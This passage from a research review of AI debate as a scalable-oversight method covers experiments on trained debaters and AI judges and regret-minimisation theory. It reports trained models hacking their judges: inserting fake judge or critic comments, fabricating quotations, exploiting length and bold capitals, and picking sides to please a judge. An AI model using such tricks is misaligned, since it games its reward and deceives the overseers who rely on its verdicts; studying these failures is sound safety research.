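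Giving some judges half as long to read would test how confusion affects their decisions. If confusion weakens the effects of evidence and jargon equally, the honest side's win rate should rise from 45% to about 48%. If confused judges rely on jargon as much as before, the win rate should fall to about 40%.

To separate random errors from shared ones, about 25 people should judge each debate, and some of them should judge a reworded version a few weeks later with the speaking order reversed. Differences between a person's two verdicts would reveal random error and any effect of the order. Questions that most of the 25 got wrong would reveal shared error. If only 34% of people could answer a question correctly, the majority of a panel this size would be wrong about 95% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly asks AI judges each question 50 times to measure random flips separately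 from systematic bias. That many repeats wouldn't work with people, because they would remember their earlier answers.

In the last part of the experiment, debaters would choose which answer to defend. Each could write 4, 16 or 64 versions of its case and use the one that did best with half of the judges. Only the other half's verdicts would count. If the honest side won less often as the number of versions grew, the liars would be finding errors that most of the judges share. A steady or rising win rate for the honest side would be encouraging, though reinforcement learning searches much harder for winning arguments.

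## What trained debaters do to imperfect judges

Training comes closest to testing whether debaters are in equilibrium, because it searches for changes of strategy that win more often and reinforces them. Unlike the debaters in most experiments with people, a trained debater receives thousands of verdicts from the same judge and can adapt to the judge's mistakes.

These training studies all use AI models as judges. Training requires more verdicts than people could easily give, and researchers can freeze an AI judge so that it never learns from experience. The results show how debaters learn to exploit a judge's errors and whether an opponent can slow this down, but they are a poor guide to which tricks would work on people. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, so people overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different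 ways. Carro and colleagues found that weaker AI judges can also be harder to help than people.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training debaters made a judge more accurate, after an attempt in 2023 found no significant improvement. Both studies assigned the debaters their answers, so training could change how they argued but not which answer they defended.

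### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its answer. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

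The game described earlier, in which Bob criticises Alice's solution, has two turns. The one-turn version leaves out the critique, and the three-turn version adds a reply from Alice. In all three, the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is right. One model plays both Alice and Bob, but neither player sees the other's private reasoning, and the judge doesn't see either's.

The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 66 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's reliability is then 0.68. If Alice learns to make her mistakes more convincing, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. Alice's average reward would rise from 0.75 to 0.93, but the judge's reliability would fall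 to 0.33.

This is roughly what happened when Alice trained without Bob. As mentioned earlier, Bob delayed the decline. Alice also reached a slightly higher peak accuracy on new problems with him in the game:

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, while with a critic it levelled off. In a subject with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy doesn't fall after its peak is much safer.

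The comparison probably makes debate look somewhat better than it is. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. She therefore learned more slowly with a critic, which may also have delayed the hacking.

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Few people would fall for a fake comment from themselves, but Alice also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed, which might work better on people.

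Alice's tricks also worked on new problems. When the researchers rewarded her for matching the known answers, she did much better on the training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the judge supplied the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a debater may be able to exploit the same flaw in a judge on many questions, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, debaters may learn to exploit a judge's general biases more easily than its mistakes about particular facts.

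### A critic that wins too easily

Bob does best when the judge rejects Alice's answer, although the usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and a more adversarial prompt led to the same behaviour.

Bob attacks right answers as well as wrong ones, so the result isn't an honest equilibrium in the usual sense. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare him to a highly motivated defence lawyer. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob's lies are acceptable as long as Alice still does best by being right.

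In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the judge favoured the longer text. Bob soon won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

The biased logit judge shows how this could happen. Suppose the judge's precision is 1, and Alice's case looks stronger than Bob's by 1 when her answer is right and weaker by 1 when it is wrong. She wins 73% of the time with a right answer and 27% with a wrong one. If the length of Bob's critique adds 4 to its apparent strength, these figures fall to about 5% and 1%. Being right now raises Alice's chance of winning by only 4 percentage points instead of 46, so almost any other influence on the verdict could outweigh it.

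Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words stopped the collapse. A player who exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit also applied to Alice's reply in the three-turn version, but not to her solution or to anyone's private reasoning. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

The collapse helps explain why Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking without such restrictions. But the 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle mistake, and it addresses only one bias. Even with the limit, Bob wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that the judge must reject Alice's solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

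Several alternatives worked less well. The judge was exploited faster during training when it chose between two solutions than when it assessed one at a time. Asking Alice to number her steps lowered her peak accuracy. Using a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than using none.

In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for being truthful. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when that alone earned the reward, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too stubborn.

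### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. This judge was exploited faster during training. It stayed most reliable with three turns and least reliable when Alice had no critic. With three turns, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and two turns. The third turn made no difference with the normal judge, which already performed well with two.

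The arguments were often dishonest. In the two-turn version, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely said she had misread the problem. In the three-turn version, Alice replied in bold and capitals and accused Bob in turn, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Her reply gave her both a chance to expose Bob's inventions and the last word. Adding a fourth turn for Bob would help show which of these mattered.

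The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and one of her solutions included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to normal. This is encouraging evidence that the incentives favor correct answers, although a prompt is much easier to override than a dishonest habit learned in training.

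To test whether the players' strategies had stabilised, the researchers matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After about 40% of training, neither player was clearly improving, and they showed no obvious cycle of tricks and countermeasures. The test compared only neighbouring versions, so a very different strategy could still beat either player.

### Worse verdicts, better answers

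Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others. The debaters in that experiment were already good at the mathematics problems, so the researchers made the task harder by restricting the debaters' private reasoning. The critic learned to make spurious objections and the judge became less reliable, yet the solver's accuracy still rose.

This is possible because Alice's incentive depends on the difference between how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. In the following invented example, 80% of her answers are right.

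| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Correct verdicts | Alice's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% | 78% | 50 points |
| Critic exploits the judge | 40% | 10% | 50% | 30 points |
| Solver exploits the judge | 99% | 95% | 80% | 4 points |

Developers who tracked only the share of correct verdicts would prefer the judge in the last row, even though it gives Alice almost no reason to be right. The judge in the middle row is the better choice because it still rewards her for a correct answer, although it is right only half the time.

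### Judge ability or the capability gap?

A more capable debater can be better at both lying and criticizing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies the second effect without any training. One model writes a solution to a coding or logic problem, another agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers.

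Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. The judge's general ability didn't predict where debate helped. In one pairing where debate didn't help, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct consultancy verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic present, that share fell to 16–31%, and the judge summarised the disagreement instead of investigating it.

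Even the successful judges may have deferred too much to the critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that one of these judges labelled about 88% of answers correctly when the critic was right but only 47% when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge mostly just agreed with the critic. That works well when the critic is honest. If training taught the critic to reject every answer and these rates stayed the same, the judge would accept 47% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. Giving right answers would still be the better strategy, but a trained critic would probably also learn to make its false objections more convincing.

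A commenter objected that this setup is closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the solution. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial and left the effects of training for later work.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the speed at which training exploits a judge depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the trained model. Wang trained two small models (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters) on grade-school mathematics, without an opponent. In the most extreme cases the judge ended up accepting everything, and one judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%.

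The table shows some of the 12 combinations. Judge ability is the chance, before training, that the judge rates a random right answer above a random wrong one. The last column is the share of its initial resistance to wrong answers that the judge eventually lost. For example, a judge that accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later has gone from rejecting 84% to rejecting 53%, so it has lost 37% of its resistance.

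| Judge | Trained model | Judge ability | Steps until half of resistance lost | Resistance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 74% | 19 | 98% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 84% | 26 | 82% |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 87% | 90 | 41% |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 84% | 44 | 67% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 83% | 25 | 85% |

The second and third rows are the most informative. The 3B judge is about six times the size of the model it judges, and the 7B judge about five times. If this ratio mattered most, training should have taken at least as long to exploit the 3B judge as the 7B judge. Instead, it exploited the 3B judge about 3.5 times sooner.

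Across all 12 combinations, the resistance lost had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's ability and −0.30 with its lead over the model. The sample is too small to show that ability matters more. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and the two solved problems about equally well. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the debaters, which is the situation debate is meant for. Results from Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge don't show which factor matters more either, because weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap between it and the debaters.

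Even an able judge can have a flaw that training finds quickly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that the best predictor of which trick a model exploits first is how often the model already produces the trick multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. For now, the judge's ability seems to better predict how badly training will exploit the judge, while the critic's advantage over the judge seems to better predict whether an opponent will help.

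### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Alice can choose her answer in Kenton's game, but she doesn't know what the judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested what models do when they have that information. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept 145 that every model answered consistently. Before a debate, they told the model about a judge who would probably disagree with it, then let it pick a side. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

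When given a description of the judge, the models often switched to the side that judge would prefer. Without a description, they rarely abandoned their earlier view. Two of the models switched more often in consultancy and the other two in debate, so having an opponent didn't reliably discourage switching.

The description was misleading, because the actual judge was another AI model instructed to be objective. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they had originally said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But these questions have no agreed answers, so the result is about sincerity rather than truth. A model that sincerely held a false belief might have the same advantage.

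The judge seemed to have consistent leanings, since it chose the same side in 78–86% of repeated trials on a question, even when the debaters changed. A debater that could learn these leanings from the judge's verdicts would have a reason to choose its side to match them. The models in this experiment tried to appeal to the judge even without such training.

The second speaker also had an advantage when the debaters took turns. It won significantly more than half the debates in all but one match-up. In 290 debates between equally matched sides, chance alone would rarely give the second speaker more than about 56% of the wins. The second speaker could see and answer the first speaker's latest argument, as Bob can when he criticises Alice's solution.

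### Learning in a game with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies

These experiments show where particular training runs ended up. Regret minimisation is a more general theory of what learning can achieve. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy all along. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret low, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

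*AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* (Hazan, 2023) estimates that a debate may have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, because almost any sequence of words is a legal move. Standard learning methods must track every strategy, which is impossible in a game this large.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) supposes instead that an AI system can find the best response to everything its opponent has done so far. A debater that always plays this best response can still do badly. Suppose argument X earns half a point in the first debate. After that, Y earns a point in every even-numbered debate and X in every odd-numbered one. A debater that always picks the argument with the higher total so far will pick X whenever Y would succeed, and Y whenever X would. It earns nothing after the first debate, although sticking to either argument would have earned a point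 in about half the debates.

The solution is to add random noise to the totals before choosing. Chen and colleagues call a system that does this a smooth optimisation oracle. Their proposed algorithm uses extreme-value noise, which also produces the logit formula. If the noise is large enough, the debater chooses X and Y about equally often and earns a point about half the time. Unlike a judge's random errors, which weaken the debaters' incentives, a debater's own randomness can help it learn.

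With a smooth oracle, total regret after T debates grows no faster than a constant times

√(T ln N),

where N is the number of strategies. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is only about 693. Ignoring the constant, average regret falls to 0.1 of the prize after about 70,000 debates and to 0.01 after about 7 million. With exact best responses, no efficient method can in general do better than regret proportional to √N, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ here.

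In games that aren't zero-sum, low regret leads to kinds of equilibrium weaker than Nash. One is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by committing to a single strategy in advance. The new algorithm also reaches a correlated equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its move even after learning what that move will be. In debate, which is zero-sum, both kinds yield a Nash equilibrium.

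The guarantee covers average play over all of training, but developers normally keep the final version of a model, which may still be cycling between strategies. The theory also assumes that the AI system can search all possible arguments for the best response. Hazan says the algorithm isn't practical yet.

Chen and colleagues tried the idea on 100 reading questions, with GPT-3.5 as both the debaters and the judge. They added noise to the judge's feedback and made the debaters' choice of words more random. With both changes, the judge chose the correct answer more often than without them, though the improvement was barely statistically significant. The models' weights never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether learning converges.

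Even perfect convergence wouldn't make the debaters honest, because the judge determines which equilibrium they reach. Suppose an honest debater beats a liar only 40% of the time, and two liars have equal chances. A debater that stays honest against a liar wins 400 of 1,000 debates on average, but would have won 500 by lying. Its regret is 100 and keeps growing at the same rate, so it has to learn to lie to keep its average regret close to zero.
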